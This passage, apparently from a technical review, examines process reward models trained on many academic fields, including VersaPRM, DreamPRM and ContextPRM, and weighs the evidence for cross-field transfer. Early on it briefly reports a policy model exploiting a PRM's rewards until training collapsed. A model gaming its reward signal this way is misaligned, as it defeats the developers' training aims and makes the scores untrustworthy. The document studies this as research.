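A set of labels can score well on this reward just by being uniform. In early trials, the score was too high when the labels placed every solution's first error at step 1 or marked no errors in any solution. Gadetsky and colleagues added a penalty that applies when more than about three quarters of the batch falls into these two patterns.

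They trained the PRM from Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on PRM800K's solutions, without the human labels. Its F1 averages 48.4 across the four parts of ProcessBench, compared with 37.2 when the same language model judges each solution separately. The gains are largest on the harder problems. ScalePRM, which started from the same base model but used a larger labeller, scores 67.5.

The unsupervised PRM looks better under best-of-8. It averaged 60.1% on three mathematics benchmarks, and an otherwise identical PRM trained on the human labels averaged 60.0%. But this is weak evidence that human labels are unnecessary, because all ten PRMs in the comparison scored between 60.0% and 60.8%, including one trained on Math-Shepherd's rollout labels.

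In reinforcement learning with a 1.5B mathematics model, rewards from the unsupervised PRM gave an average accuracy about 4 points higher than rewards for correct final answers. With a 7B mathematics model, training on the human-labelled PRM's rewards collapsed in fewer than 50 iterations because the model learned to exploit them, while training on the unsupervised PRM's rewards ran to the end. With a general 7B model, training collapsed with both PRMs, but later with the unsupervised one. The researchers have not fully explained the difference.

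All these tests were in mathematics, and even the model's instructions describe it as a judge of mathematical reasoning. The method could run on legal or historical solutions without an answer key, but its signal comes entirely from the language model's existing estimates of what is plausible.

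## Training one model on a mixture of fields

Developers build a PRM in much the same way whatever the step labels mean. They take an existing language model and train it to predict the label at the end of each step. They must choose which model to start from, how many of its weights to change, and how much each field should count.

### From labelled steps to a score

In VersaPRM, Zeng and colleagues put a marker after every step, a run of four newline characters that shows where the model must give a score. At any point in a text, a language model assigns each possible next token a number called a logit, and a higher logit means a likelier token. At the marker, only two logits matter: $\ell_+$ for the token "+", meaning a correct step, and $\ell_-$ for the token "-", meaning an incorrect one. They give the step's score:

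$$r_t=\frac{e^{\ell_+}}{e^{\ell_+}+e^{\ell_-}} .$$

Logits of 2.0 and 0.5 give a score of 0.82. If the label is "correct", the cross-entropy loss at that marker is $-\log 0.82\approx 0.20$. If the label is "incorrect", the loss is $-\log 0.18\approx 1.70$, so training lowers the score strongly. The loss excludes the words of the solution because the model is learning to judge steps, not write them. Language models of this kind process text from left to right, so each score depends only on the question and the steps up to that marker, and a single pass through a solution produces all its scores.

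Pisano and Navigli also use markers, but they add a small network on top of the language model that outputs one number per marker. They train it with squared error, which suits labels with several grades.

### Nine correct steps for every incorrect one

In VersaPRM's training data, only 9.7% of the labelled steps are incorrect. A PRM that gave every step a score of 0.903, whatever the text, would have an average loss of 0.32, compared with 0.69 for one that scored every step 0.5. It would also classify 90% of the steps correctly. Overall accuracy is therefore a poor measure of whether a PRM trained on this data has learned to find errors.

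Dropping the steps after the first error adds to the imbalance because it leaves only one negative label per faulty solution. *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning* (2025) justifies this rule by arguing that the correctness of the later steps is hard to define.

The rule also limits the PRM to learning whether a step contains the first error, given that all earlier steps are correct. Its training data includes no steps after an error, so its scores for those steps are unreliable. Minimum aggregation still works as long as the first error gets a low score, because high scores on later steps cannot raise the minimum. Those high scores can raise an average, which may be one reason the minimum worked best for VersaPRM.

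Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* that cross-entropy training on such lopsided labels makes PRMs approve plausible but wrong steps. They report that 73.1% of the steps in PRM800K are correct, but only 14.2% of the solutions are correct throughout. On PRMBench, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B accepted 95% of the correct steps but rejected only 31% of the wrong ones.

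The evidence that imbalance causes this is weaker. In the same comparison, GPT-4o, a general-purpose model, also leaned towards approval, accepting 83% of correct steps and catching 58% of wrong ones. GenPRM-7B, a generative PRM, leaned towards rejection, catching 74% of wrong steps but accepting only 52% of correct ones.

False approvals do particular harm under best-of-N. Suppose a judge gives each solution a simple yes or no, approves every right solution, and also approves a share $\alpha$ of the wrong ones. If a share $p$ of all solutions is right, then with many samples the chosen solution is right with probability

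$$\frac{p}{p+(1-p)\,\alpha}.$$

For $p=0.4$ and $\alpha=0.3$ this is 69%, and more samples will not raise it. A judge that rejects some correct solutions but never approves a wrong one does not have this limit.

PRMs give graded scores, and best-of-N uses only the ranking of those scores. If the imbalance raised all scores together, it would not change which solution is chosen. This may explain why showing the model more errors does little. In *Athena* (2025), a study of PRMs for questions with images, sampling faulty solutions twice as often raised best-of-8 accuracy from 74.8% to 75.2%, and sampling them ten times as often gave 74.9%. VersaPRM's artificial errors made no significant difference either. *TIM-PRM* (2025) gives faulty solutions extra weight in the loss to keep the model from answering "correct" every time.

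Agrawal and colleagues had more success by changing the loss. They trained the Qwen model on pairs of possible next steps to score the right step higher than the wrong one. With added hard examples and a gradual increase in difficulty, the share of wrong steps it approved fell from 69% to 47%, while the share of correct steps it rejected rose from 4% to 13%. Ordinary training with added examples only reduced false approvals to 67%. The training data came entirely from mathematics, so the method remains untested on a mixture of fields.

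### Starting point, base model and tuning method

Zeng and colleagues trained several versions of VersaPRM on the same multi-field data, each for one pass through the data. They present the comparisons as graphs and report no exact values or repeated runs. The direction of a large difference is probably reliable, but a small difference could be due to chance.

The final VersaPRM starts from a Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct model that had already undergone full training on PRM800K. A version that started from the plain Llama model did worse in mathematics and about equally well in other fields. Zeng and colleagues conclude that earlier exposure to mathematics helps a PRM make use of multi-field data. A simpler explanation is that the extra mathematics training helped with mathematics. If it had made the later training more effective, the other fields should have improved too.

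Before the multi-field training stage, the mathematics PRM beat majority voting by 3.00 points in mathematics and 0.86 points in the nine distant fields, using weighted voting over 16 solutions. After it, the gains were 6.47 and 3.31 points. Most of VersaPRM's advantage outside mathematics therefore came from this second stage.

Another version, which started from Qwen-2.5-Math-7B-Instruct and was also trained on PRM800K first, did worse than the Llama version. Zeng and colleagues attribute this to the Qwen model's specialisation in mathematics, which left it with too little general knowledge to benefit from the other fields. That is plausible, but the two models also come from different developers, and a Llama model wrote all the solutions. A general-purpose Qwen model of the same size would have been a better control.

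The tuning method mattered as well. Full fine-tuning changes every weight in the model. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) keeps the original weights fixed and learns a small correction to some of the weight matrices. It replaces a matrix $W$ with

$$W+\frac{a}{r}\,BA,$$

where $B$ has only $r$ columns, $A$ has only $r$ rows, and $a$ sets the size of the correction. Pisano and Navigli, for example, set both $r$ and $a$ to 64. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, this leaves about 0.5 million numbers to learn instead of 16.8 million.

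VersaPRM was trained with LoRA, and a fully fine-tuned version did worse. Zeng and colleagues suggest that poorly chosen settings may have led to overfitting. Overfitting is possible even in a single pass over the data, because each question appears with about 15 different solutions and the model could learn the answers to particular questions. Zeng and colleagues report only one learning rate for each method, $10^{-4}$ for LoRA and $1.25\times10^{-6}$ for full fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning might have done as well with a better rate, so the result is a weak basis for preferring LoRA in general.

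They also trained a smaller PRM from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. It improved on majority voting less than an 8B PRM that also started from a plain language model did, but the pattern across fields was similar. So a PRM can help even when it is smaller than the generator, which had 8 billion parameters here. They did not test whether a PRM much larger than 8B would gain more from the same data.

### How much each field counts

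VersaPRM uses at most 500 questions per field, but this limit doesn't give the fields equal influence, partly because some fields had fewer questions. Ordinary cross-entropy training also weights every step label equally, so a field with ten-step solutions has twice the weight of one with five-step solutions. Early errors reduce a field's weight further because the data omit all later steps. If the generator usually made a mistake at the first step in some field, that field would contribute very few labels.

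An alternative is to learn the weights. *DreamPRM* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025) does this for 15 training "domains", which are multimodal datasets of questions about images, not academic fields such as law or medicine. The datasets cover science, charts, geometry and common sense. Each has about 1,000 examples, with step labels generated from rollouts.

The method has two levels. At the lower level, the PRM learns from all the datasets, with a weight $\alpha_k$ on the loss of dataset $k$. If $r_i$ is the PRM's score for step $i$ and $p_i$ is the share of successful rollouts from that step, then

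$$\phi^*(\alpha)=\arg\min_\phi\sum_{k=1}^{15}\alpha_k L_k(\phi),\qquad L_k(\phi)=\sum_{i\in k}(r_i-p_i)^2,$$

where $\phi$ stands for the PRM's parameters. The upper level chooses the weights that make the resulting PRM most accurate on a separate validation set, about 1,000 questions from MMMU, a benchmark that spans 30 subjects. It first combines the step scores of each solution $S$ and then compares the result with $c_S$, which is 1 if the final answer is right and 0 otherwise:

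$$\min_\alpha\sum_{S}\big(\sigma(A_S)-c_S\big)^2,\qquad A_S=\sum_{i}\log\frac{r_i}{1-r_i}.$$

The function $\sigma$ turns the total back into a number between 0 and 1. For step scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, the odds of 9, 4 and 2/3 multiply to 24, which gives $24/25=0.96$. The loss is then 0.0016 if the answer is right and 0.92 if it is wrong. Unlike minimum aggregation, this formula lets strong steps outweigh a weak one.

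Training a new PRM for every possible set of weights would take far too long. Cao and colleagues therefore alternate between five training steps for the PRM and one update of the weights, much as FunPRM does when it corrects labels for code. The version with a single training step shows how this works. If $g_k$ is the gradient of $L_k$ and $\beta$ the learning rate, the PRM's new parameters are $\phi'=\phi-\beta\sum_k\alpha_k g_k$, and the validation loss changes with each weight as follows:

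$$\frac{\partial L_{\text{val}}(\phi')}{\partial\alpha_k}=-\beta\; g_k\cdot\nabla L_{\text{val}}(\phi').$$

A dataset's weight rises if training on it also reduces the validation loss. Suppose the PRM has only two parameters and the validation gradient is (0.8, 0.2). One dataset has the gradient (1, 0) and another has (−0.5, 1), so their dot products with the validation gradient are 0.8 and −0.2. If an update adds 0.1 times each dot product to that dataset's weight, the weights change from 1.00 each to 1.08 and 0.98. These differences accumulate over thousands of updates.

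All 15 weights started at 1.0. AI2D, a set of fairly easy questions about science diagrams, ended with the lowest weight, 0.55, and M3CoT, which requires several steps of reasoning, ended with the highest, 1.49. By the end, an error on M3CoT therefore counted 2.7 times as much as one on AI2D. Cao and colleagues interpret the weights as a sign of dataset quality, but they have no separate measure of quality to check this against.

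The next table compares equal weights with learned ones. An 8B model wrote eight solutions per question, and a 2B PRM chose among them.

| Benchmark | Majority voting (%) | PRM with equal weights (%) | PRM with learned weights (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| WeMath | 56.4 | 54.2 | 57.4 |
| MathVista | 67.1 | 67.2 | 68.9 |
| MathVision | 20.7 | 20.6 | 22.1 |
| MM-Vet | 57.4 | 58.9 | 61.4 |
| MMStar | 59.6 | 60.8 | 62.3 |

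The PRM trained with learned dataset weights scored 1.5 to 3.2 points higher than the one trained with equal weights, or 2.1 on average. The PRM trained with equal weights on the 15 datasets beat majority voting by an average of only 0.1 points.

However, the learned weights don't explain all of the improvement. When Cao and colleagues kept the two-level training but removed the validation loss based on combined scores, the average fell from 54.4% to 52.4%, almost the same as with equal weights (52.3%). Learning the weights helped only when the validation task resembled how the PRM would later choose among solutions. Using the same approach for law, medicine and history would require a validation set that represents all three, since training will favour whatever that set contains.

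*DreamPRM-1.5* (2025) goes further and learns a weight for each training example. In a straightforward version of this, training often diverged or oscillated.

### When fields help or hinder each other

The gradient products in DreamPRM also describe how training on one field affects another. If the two fields' gradients point in similar directions, training on one improves the other. If they point in opposite directions, training on one undoes progress in the other, which researchers call interference.

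Pisano and Navigli ran the closest test with a PRM, mixing mathematics data with planning problems such as stacking blocks or moving cars by ferry. A planning program grades each possible action from 0 (cannot be carried out) to 1 (part of an optimal plan), with dead ends, backtracking and valid but inefficient actions in between. Templates then turn the problems and actions into English.

Each PRM was trained once on mathematics data alone and once with an equal number of planning examples added. The base model, squared-error loss and LoRA settings stayed the same, but the total amount of data doubled. The table shows F1 scores for finding the first error, with and without the planning data.

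| Base model and mathematics data | MR-Ben, mathematics | MR-Ben, other fields | ProcessBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, PRM800K | 47.5 → 53.6 | 27.6 → 33.5 | 60.6 → 62.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, PRM800K | 39.3 → 44.4 | 25.9 → 35.7 | 46.9 → 49.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Math-Shepherd | 25.8 → 43.2 | 4.6 → 18.4 | 30.4 → 44.0 |

Planning data helped in every column, including biology and medicine, which have little in common with block-stacking problems. The only sign of interference was on the hardest mathematics problems. With PRM800K, both base models lost nearly 2 points on Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level problems, and Llama also lost 2.3 points on OlympiadBench.

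Better coverage is only one possible reason for the gains. The planning labels are also much more precise than rollout labels, and the largest improvement came where the original labels were worst. The PRM trained on Math-Shepherd alone recognised 95.9% of the correct solutions on OlympiadBench but found the error in only 7.3% of the faulty ones. With planning data, the figures were 81.1% and 19.2%, so part of the gain came from making the PRM less likely to approve a solution. A control with the same number of additional mathematics examples would have shown how much of the gain came from more data alone.

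The table also supports Zeng and colleagues' explanation of why the Qwen version of VersaPRM is weaker. After training on PRM800K alone, the Qwen-based PRM scored slightly higher than the Llama-based one outside mathematics. Adding planning data raised the Llama model by 9.8 points and the Qwen model by 5.9, which put Llama ahead. A general-purpose model seems to benefit more from training outside mathematics.

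Interference was clearer in *RM-OPD* (Su, Pan and colleagues, 2026), which studied generative reward models that compare two complete answers rather than score steps. It trained a 7B model by reinforcement learning, first on mathematics, then on mathematics and code, and finally with safety added. The base model and training method stayed the same, but the amount of data grew. Mathematics accuracy on the RewardBench benchmark was 96.4% after training on mathematics alone, 94.0% with code added and 92.6% with all three fields. All three results were above the untrained model's 86.6%. Averaged over four benchmarks, adding code did little harm, but adding safety lowered the mathematics score by 2.96 points.

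Su and colleagues reduced that drop to 0.97 points by training a separate specialist for each field and then using the specialists to teach a single model. Mathematics made up 63% of the text the model generated in training, compared with 22% for code and 15% for safety. When they did not correct this imbalance, accuracy was 3.4 points lower in code and 2.5 points lower in safety, while mathematics barely changed. Fields whose solutions have many steps could similarly dominate the training of a discriminative PRM, and reweighting would be an easy fix.

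Adjusting the proportions of a mixture is not always enough to match training on a single field. *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery* (2026) compares several ratios of mathematics to chat when training the answering model itself with reinforcement learning. Every mixture did worse than the best model trained for a single field. By contrast, *Visual-ERM* (2026), which trains a reward model to compare images of charts, tables and vector graphics, reports that the mixture worked best overall. A model trained only on tables had an F1 of 53.6 on tables and 17.1 on charts.

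These results suggest that interference depends on how similar the standards of judgment are. Errors in reading a table resemble errors in reading a chart, but a safety judge must sometimes prefer a refusal to a helpful answer, which is never the aim in mathematics. VersaPRM's 14 fields all use the same standard, whether a step is correct, so serious interference seems less likely there. None of these experiments tests several ratios of fields in a PRM's training data while keeping the total fixed. However, Zeng and colleagues compared a mixed set with a mathematics-only set of equal size, and the mixture did not reduce performance, even in mathematics.

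## What covering more fields contributes

With 16 solutions per question, VersaPRM answers 61.22% of the 14-field test correctly and majority voting answers 57.15%, a difference of 4.07 points, or about 84 of the 2,059 questions. LlamaPRM800K, the mathematics PRM that Zeng and colleagues trained further to make VersaPRM, gains only 1.01 points over majority voting from the same solutions. About three quarters of VersaPRM's improvement therefore comes from the multi-field training.

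But that training also added more data, new labels and examples from the benchmark used for testing, so we can't tell how much of the overall gain came from covering more fields.

### Gains in each field

The table shows each model's gain over majority voting with weighted voting, in percentage points. The last column is the difference between the two gains, which is what multi-field training added. The numbers of training solutions come from Lee and colleagues, who reuse VersaPRM's data.

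| Field | Training solutions | LlamaPRM800K | VersaPRM | Added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 7,806 | +0.97 | +7.93 | 6.96 |
| Chemistry | 6,537 | +1.80 | +7.46 | 5.66 |
| Philosophy | 3,125 | +0.47 | +4.30 | 3.83 |
| Biology | 6,420 | +1.00 | +4.62 | 3.62 |
| Mathematics | 6,940 | +3.00 | +6.47 | 3.47 |
| Physics | 6,680 | +2.94 | +6.34 | 3.40 |
| Engineering | 6,032 | +0.60 | +3.60 | 3.00 |
| Psychology | 7,901 | +0.27 | +2.93 | 2.66 |
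| Computer science | 1,638 | +0.60 | +2.80 | 2.20 |
| Other | 7,824 | +1.54 | +3.47 | 1.93 |
| Business | 6,969 | +1.28 | +3.16 | 1.88 |
| Economics | 7,749 | +0.40 | +2.27 | 1.87 |
| Health | 7,202 | +1.14 | +2.14 | 1.00 |
| History | 1,275 | +0.67 | +1.47 | 0.80 |

VersaPRM's largest gain over majority voting is 7.93 points in law, but law also had the most room for improvement, because majority voting gets 64% of the law questions wrong. The gain cuts those errors by about 12%. In biology, where majority voting gets only 25% wrong, a gain of 4.62 points cuts errors by 19%. Chemistry and mathematics also have larger percentage reductions in errors than law, while history has a reduction of only 3%.

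The figures for individual fields are imprecise. If VersaPRM corrected 17 of the majority vote's wrong answers in law and replaced 5 of its right answers with wrong ones, the net gain of 12 would have a standard error of about $\sqrt{17+5}\approx 4.7$ questions, or 3 points. The consistency across fields is better evidence. VersaPRM beats its starting model in all 14 fields, which would have a one in 16,384 chance of happening if the two models were equally good and the fields were independent.

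The paper's pooled figures also differ slightly from its field results. VersaPRM's pooled gain in the nine distant fields is 3.31 points, but its gains in the separate fields average 3.6. In the math-adjacent fields, the two figures are 4.47 and 5.05. The fields are nearly equal in size, so weighting can't explain the gaps. The most likely reason is that the pooled figures use different random draws of 16 solutions. If so, a difference of a few tenths of a point between two PRMs means little.

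VersaPRM's lead over LlamaPRM800K does not grow with a field's distance from mathematics. In the table, it averages 3.5 points in mathematics, 3.6 in the math-adjacent fields and 2.7 in the distant ones. Zeng and colleagues stress that the lead over mathematics PRMs does grow with distance, and this is true against the Qwen PRM, where it rises from 1.67 points in mathematics to 2.91 in the nine distant fields. LlamaPRM800K is the better comparison because it differs from VersaPRM only in the last stage of training.

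The multi-field stage helped more in mathematics, where the model had already had extensive training, than in the average distant field, although law gained twice as much as mathematics. Practice with ten-option questions and with solutions by Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is a more natural explanation for the gain in mathematics than the new fields are. The earlier training on PRM800K contained neither, so practice with both may have helped in every field.

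The amount of training data per field explains little of the variation in points added. History has the fewest training questions (81) and the fewest points added, but philosophy ranks third in points added with only 199 questions, and health ranks second from last with 456. Across the 14 fields, the correlation between the number of training solutions and the points added is about 0.26, which could easily be chance.

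### Search and stronger generators

Weighted voting uses a PRM only after the generator has finished. Zeng and colleagues also used VersaPRM to guide the generator as it wrote solutions, in two ways. One was beam search, in which the generator might write 16 versions of the first step and the search keeps the four that VersaPRM scores highest. The generator then writes four versions of the next step for each, which makes 16 again, and the cycle repeats until the solutions are complete.

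Monte Carlo tree search can go back to a branch that it passed over earlier. From a partial solution $s$, it moves to the continuation $c$ with the highest value of

$$Q(c)+w\sqrt{\frac{\ln n(s)}{n(c)}},$$

where $Q(c)$ is the best PRM score found so far along that branch, $n$ counts visits, and $w$ sets how much the search favours neglected branches. Suppose one continuation has a score of 0.8 after nine visits and another has 0.7 after one, their parent has had ten visits, and $w=0.2$. The values are 0.90 and 1.00, so the search tries the weaker branch again. When it reaches the end of the explored part, it completes the solution by repeatedly taking the highest-scoring next step. If the finished solution scores better than anything found before on that branch, the search raises the scores of the steps leading to it.

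Over all 14 fields, tree search did better than beam search, and both beat majority voting. VersaPRM did better than LlamaPRM800K with either search method. During a search the PRM scores unfinished solutions, so its scores can't depend only on whether a final answer looks plausible. VersaPRM's advantage is therefore some evidence that multi-field training improved the step scores, although both search methods also use the PRM to choose among the finished solutions.

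VersaPRM also helped when Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct wrote the solutions, and the pattern across PRMs was similar. This model also labelled VersaPRM's training data, so a small PRM improved on the answers of its own labeller. This is possible because the 70B model had the reference answers when labelling but not when answering the test questions. VersaPRM may therefore have learned something from the reference answers that the 70B model lacks.

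Results from Lee and colleagues suggest that the benefit shrinks as the generator improves. They trained a 14B discriminative PRM on the same labelled solutions from all 14 fields and used it for best-of-16. It beat majority voting by 12.0 points with the 3B SmolLM3 as the generator, by 7.3 points with the 8B Llama model and by only 0.6 points with the 70B one. A PRM probably helps most when it contains knowledge that the generator lacks.

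The result for the 8B generator also shows how much the base model matters. VersaPRM's 4.07 points came from the same fields, labels and pool of solutions, though with weighted voting instead of best-of-N. The larger PRM's 7.3 points must come mainly from its different base model, a 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen trained to reason on DeepSeek-R1's outputs.

Zeng and colleagues tried one much stronger generator, DeepSeek-R1 itself, a reasoning model from January 2025. Their budget limited the test to the law questions, with 16 solutions each. VersaPRM did slightly better than majority voting and also beat the Qwen mathematics PRM. They conclude that large reasoning models can still benefit from PRMs, but a slight improvement on 145 questions may mean only one or two more correct answers. The experiment gives little reason to expect that an 8B PRM would help today's far stronger models.

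### The same amount of data from one field or from many

The best evidence on coverage is a comparison by Zeng and colleagues, who tested whether familiarity with MMLU-Pro's questions and the generator's writing style could alone explain VersaPRM's results. If so, training on mathematics questions from MMLU-Pro should work as well as training on a mixture of fields.

Two versions of LlamaPRM800K were trained further, one on only the mathematics part of VersaPRM's training data (500 questions and 6,940 solutions) and the other on a random selection of the same size from all the fields. The same models had written and labelled the solutions in both sets, but the sets differed in the fields they covered.

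The model trained on a mixture of fields did better than the one trained only on mathematics, both in other fields and, by a small margin, in mathematics. A random selection of 6,940 solutions would contain only about 570 from mathematics, so its gain in mathematics came with about a twelfth of the mathematics data. Zeng and colleagues suggest that what the model learned from other fields carried over to mathematics.

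The mathematics result has the weaker support of the two, since the test has only 150 mathematics questions and the paper shows the scores as curves from what appears to be one training run per version. A simpler explanation than transfer is that LlamaPRM800K had already been trained on all of PRM800K, so another 500 mathematics questions may have improved it very little. The mixture would then look better in comparison even if the extra fields had no special benefit for mathematics.

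The same point limits the result outside mathematics. The experiment shows that adding data from other fields helps a PRM already trained on mathematics more than adding more mathematics does, but it does not show that 14 fields are better than two. An equally large set of solutions from law or psychology alone might have done as well as the mixture, and Zeng and colleagues didn't try one.

The comparison rules out some explanations for VersaPRM's gains. The mathematics-only version was also trained on ten-option questions with solutions by the 8B Llama model, and its labels also came from a 70B model that had access to the reference answers. If these features alone explained the gains, the mathematics-only version would have matched the mixed one. The labelling scheme therefore cannot by itself explain why VersaPRM does better outside mathematics than a PRM trained on mathematics.

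Label accuracy can still differ between fields when the labelling scheme is the same. The manual check of VersaPRM's labels covered 30 questions and gave no results by field, so it doesn't show whether the labeller was as reliable in psychology as in mathematics. The number of labels can also differ between fields with the same number of solutions, because solutions in different fields have different numbers of steps and fail at different points.

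The two versions may also differ in how many different questions they were trained on. The paper says they were trained on equal numbers of questions and solutions, but it doesn't explain how the random selection worked. If the researchers drew individual solutions, the selection would cover about 4,100 questions, because each question has about 15 solutions in the full data. The mathematics set has only 500 questions. A PRM trained on 14 or more attempts at each question can more easily memorise the answers, while one trained on one or two attempts has to learn something more general. Training on 6,940 solutions spread over several thousand mathematics questions would have separated the effect of more varied questions from the effect of more fields.

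The size of the effect is also uncertain, because both versions used about 8% of VersaPRM's training data. With twelve times as much data, a mathematics-only model might partly catch up, or it might stop improving early and fall further behind.

### Testing each field with and without the others

Lee and colleagues instead tested whether data from other fields helps a reward model in a field that its training already covers. For each of the 14 fields, they trained one model on that field alone and compared its best-of-16 accuracy in that field with that of a model trained on all the fields together. They did this for all four types of reward model, using the same 14B base model. They averaged the results over five runs, which makes them less subject to chance than VersaPRM's.

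The discriminative models did much worse when trained on only one field. The drop was slightly larger for the outcome reward model than for the PRM. Lee and colleagues attribute this to the outcome model having fewer labels, since it gets one per solution, while VersaPRM's data contain almost six labelled steps per solution. The generative models did only slightly worse, and in some fields they did better when trained without the other 13.

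The losses of the discriminative models don't measure the value of coverage alone, because the amount of data changed along with the number of fields. The full set has 84,098 solutions, which is 11 times as many as psychology alone, 27 times as many as philosophy and 66 times as many as history.

The training schedule makes the difference more serious. Each model went through its data once, in batches of 16 solutions, so the all-field model received about 5,260 updates, the psychology model about 490 and the history model only 80. VersaPRM started from a mathematics PRM, but these models started from a language model that had never scored steps, and 80 updates is very little training for learning to do so.

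Another of the group's experiments suggests that too little training can lower accuracy. When they halved the learning rate of the discriminative PRM trained on all the fields, its accuracy fell from 65.55% to 64.04%, even though it still had thousands of updates. The single-field models had far fewer updates, and Lee and colleagues don't appear to have adjusted the learning rate or the number of passes over the data to compensate.

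In history, the smallest field, the generative models had only slightly more examples than the discriminative models. The reasoning model QwQ-32B wrote four checks for each solution, and consensus filtering removed almost three quarters of those for history. Based on the published survival rates, the generative PRM for history learned from about 1,330 checks and the generative outcome model from about 1,450, compared with 1,275 solutions for the discriminative models. But each check is a long text, and a generative model learns from every word of it, while a discriminative PRM gets only one bit of information per step.

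The generative models also start with most of the skill they need, because their base model can already reason through a problem in writing. Training mainly has to teach it to use that ability to check someone else's solution, whereas a discriminative model has to learn how to turn what it knows into a score.

The discriminative models may have lost more than the generative ones because the other 13 fields served largely as extra training in scoring. If those fields had supplied knowledge essential for judging, say, law solutions, the generative models should also have done worse without them, but they mostly did not. If the benefit did come largely from extra training, more data from the same field might have worked just as well.

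This could have been tested by training one more model per field, on solutions drawn from all 14 fields but no more numerous than that field's own set. For psychology, that would be 7,901 solutions. If this model did as well on psychology questions as the psychology model, a mixture would be as useful as data from the field itself. If it did worse, the advantage of the full set would have to come from its size.

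### Training on one field and testing on others

*ContextPRM* comes closest to isolating transfer between fields. It trained separate PRMs on individual fields and tested each one on its own field and the others. All of them started from LlamaPRM800K and used the paper's own labels and its short input, which contains only a step and the one before it. The next table gives the average gains over majority voting reported in the paper's text and the size of each training set.

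| Training data | Training solutions | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Psychology | 7,901 | 3.6 |
| Philosophy | 3,125 | 3.4 |
| Health | 7,202 | 2.9 |
| Physics | 6,680 | 1.7 |
| History | 1,275 | 1.2 |
| All fields (VersaPRM) | 84,098 | 2.7 |

According to these figures, a PRM trained on philosophy alone does better than VersaPRM with a twenty-seventh of the data. This is weaker evidence against the need for wide coverage than it seems, because the philosophy PRM also differs from VersaPRM in its labels, input format and number of passes over the data (three instead of one). No single-field PRM used VersaPRM's labels and input format, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of *ContextPRM*'s method from the effect of the choice of field.

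It is also unclear which test fields the averages cover. The paper reports VersaPRM's 2.7-point gain as applying to the fields that are not math-adjacent. But the abstract of *ContextPRM* reports a 2.2-point gain for VersaPRM in the nine distant fields, and Zeng and colleagues report 3.31 for the same nine. Some of this variation may come from different numbers of solutions per question.

The claim that one field can replace 14 depends on the baseline, for which the two papers give different figures. Against 3.31 points, only the psychology and philosophy models do better, by about four questions and one question respectively out of 1,309. If the averages cover all 14 fields, the corresponding figure from Zeng and colleagues is 4.07 points, and none of the listed single-field models beats VersaPRM.

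The averages may also include some models' own training fields. Psychology, philosophy, health and history are among the nine distant fields, but physics is not. If a psychology-trained PRM gained 9 points on psychology questions and 3 points in each of the other eight fields, its average gain would be 3.7 points, even though it gained only 3 points from transfer. A physics-trained PRM's average would not be raised in this way.

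Even so, transfer between fields does seem to occur. LlamaPRM800K, the starting model, gains only 0.86 points in the distant fields. Training on psychology alone apparently added more than 2 points to that, and even a very large gain on the psychology questions could account for only part of the increase. The history model gains 1.2 points, hardly more than the starting model.

*ContextPRM* offers two explanations for the differences between fields. The first is that the starting model had already been trained on a great deal of mathematics, so it had more to learn from psychology than from physics. The second is that philosophy, psychology and health rely more on logic, while history and physics rely more on knowledge. This grouping is hard to accept as it stands, because physics problems usually involve long chains of inference, and the health questions include a factual one about which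 vitamin the body needs to break down fatty acids.

Novelty explains the result for physics better than the amount of training data does, since physics has more than twice as many training solutions as philosophy but half the average gain. Novelty doesn't explain the result for history, which is at least as far from mathematics as psychology is. History's small training set could explain it, since it has 1,275 solutions to only 81 questions. These explanations are hard to separate with only one model per field.

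The full version of ContextPRM, which adds the remaining fields but keeps the same labels and input, gained 6.5 points in the nine distant fields. The psychology model gained roughly half as much, provided that both averages cover the same nine fields. But the full version also had over ten times as much data, and part of its lead would probably have appeared even if all the additional data had come from psychology. The experiment by Lee and colleagues also increased the number of fields and the amount of data together.

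### Training and testing on the same benchmark

The training and test questions in all three experiments came from MMLU-Pro. The two sets don't overlap, but a question in one may still come from the same textbook or exam as a question in the other, or test the same legal rule.

The law questions are a good example. Lee and colleagues print two from the training set. In one, a shopper sees a display case about to fall on a stranger and does nothing, and the question is whether she had a duty to act. In the other, a neighbour wants to testify that an injured man always crosses the street outside the crosswalk. Like the case of the football fan, both describe a short incident and ask how a single rule applies to it. Training a PRM on 500 such questions covers many of the rules that the 145 test questions are likely to involve. That training would help much less with a real contract or a full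 judgment.

The overlap could be even closer in philosophy. The question about Shapiro's claims on illegal drugs depends on a particular text. If the training set contains another question about the same text, the PRM could learn what Shapiro argues and use it in the test. Zeng and colleagues don't report checking for questions that share a source, so we don't know how often this happens.

The equal-size comparison still has this problem. Both PRMs trained on the benchmark's format, but only the mixed one saw law questions from the same source as the law test. A random selection of that size would include about 640 law solutions, compared with none in the mathematics set. The mixed PRM's advantage in law could therefore come from better judgment of legal reasoning or from familiarity with the particular rules this benchmark tests. Familiarity with those rules would be of little use to anyone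 checking other legal work.

Familiarity with the answer options might also help. A PRM reads all ten options along with the solution, so it could learn that right answers in law tend to be phrased in a certain way, perhaps with a specific legal reason after the "yes" or "no". It would not learn this from mathematics options, which are mostly numbers. Learning such patterns from the mixture would raise accuracy in law without improving the PRM's ability to find errors.

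This objection applies less to the single-field results in *ContextPRM*. If a PRM is trained only on psychology questions, any gain in law can't come from familiar legal rules, although clues in the wording of the options might still carry over. Chi and Wang's PRMs, trained on artificial logic problems, avoid the overlap altogether and still beat majority voting on the non-mathematical part of MMLU-Pro. However, the size of their gains can't be compared with VersaPRM's because the generators were different.

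A stricter way to test coverage would be to train a PRM on 13 of the 14 fields and test it on the remaining one, using questions from another source. If adding fields without enlarging the training set still improved accuracy in the held-out field, the gain could not come from familiar questions or extra data. None of the three papers reports such a test. Lee and colleagues evaluate their all-field models on separate medical and law exams, but mainly to compare types of reward model. Zeng and colleagues leave open-ended questions to future work.

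## How far a mathematics-trained PRM transfers to code and other tasks

A PRM trained only on mathematics can choose among programs about as well as one trained on code. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) found this in *From Mathematical Reasoning to Code*, using two large PRMs and three generators. The result is surprising, since mathematics PRMs barely help in law or history. But the two training sets differed in more than their subject, so the result may not mean that a PRM can do without data from the field where it is used.

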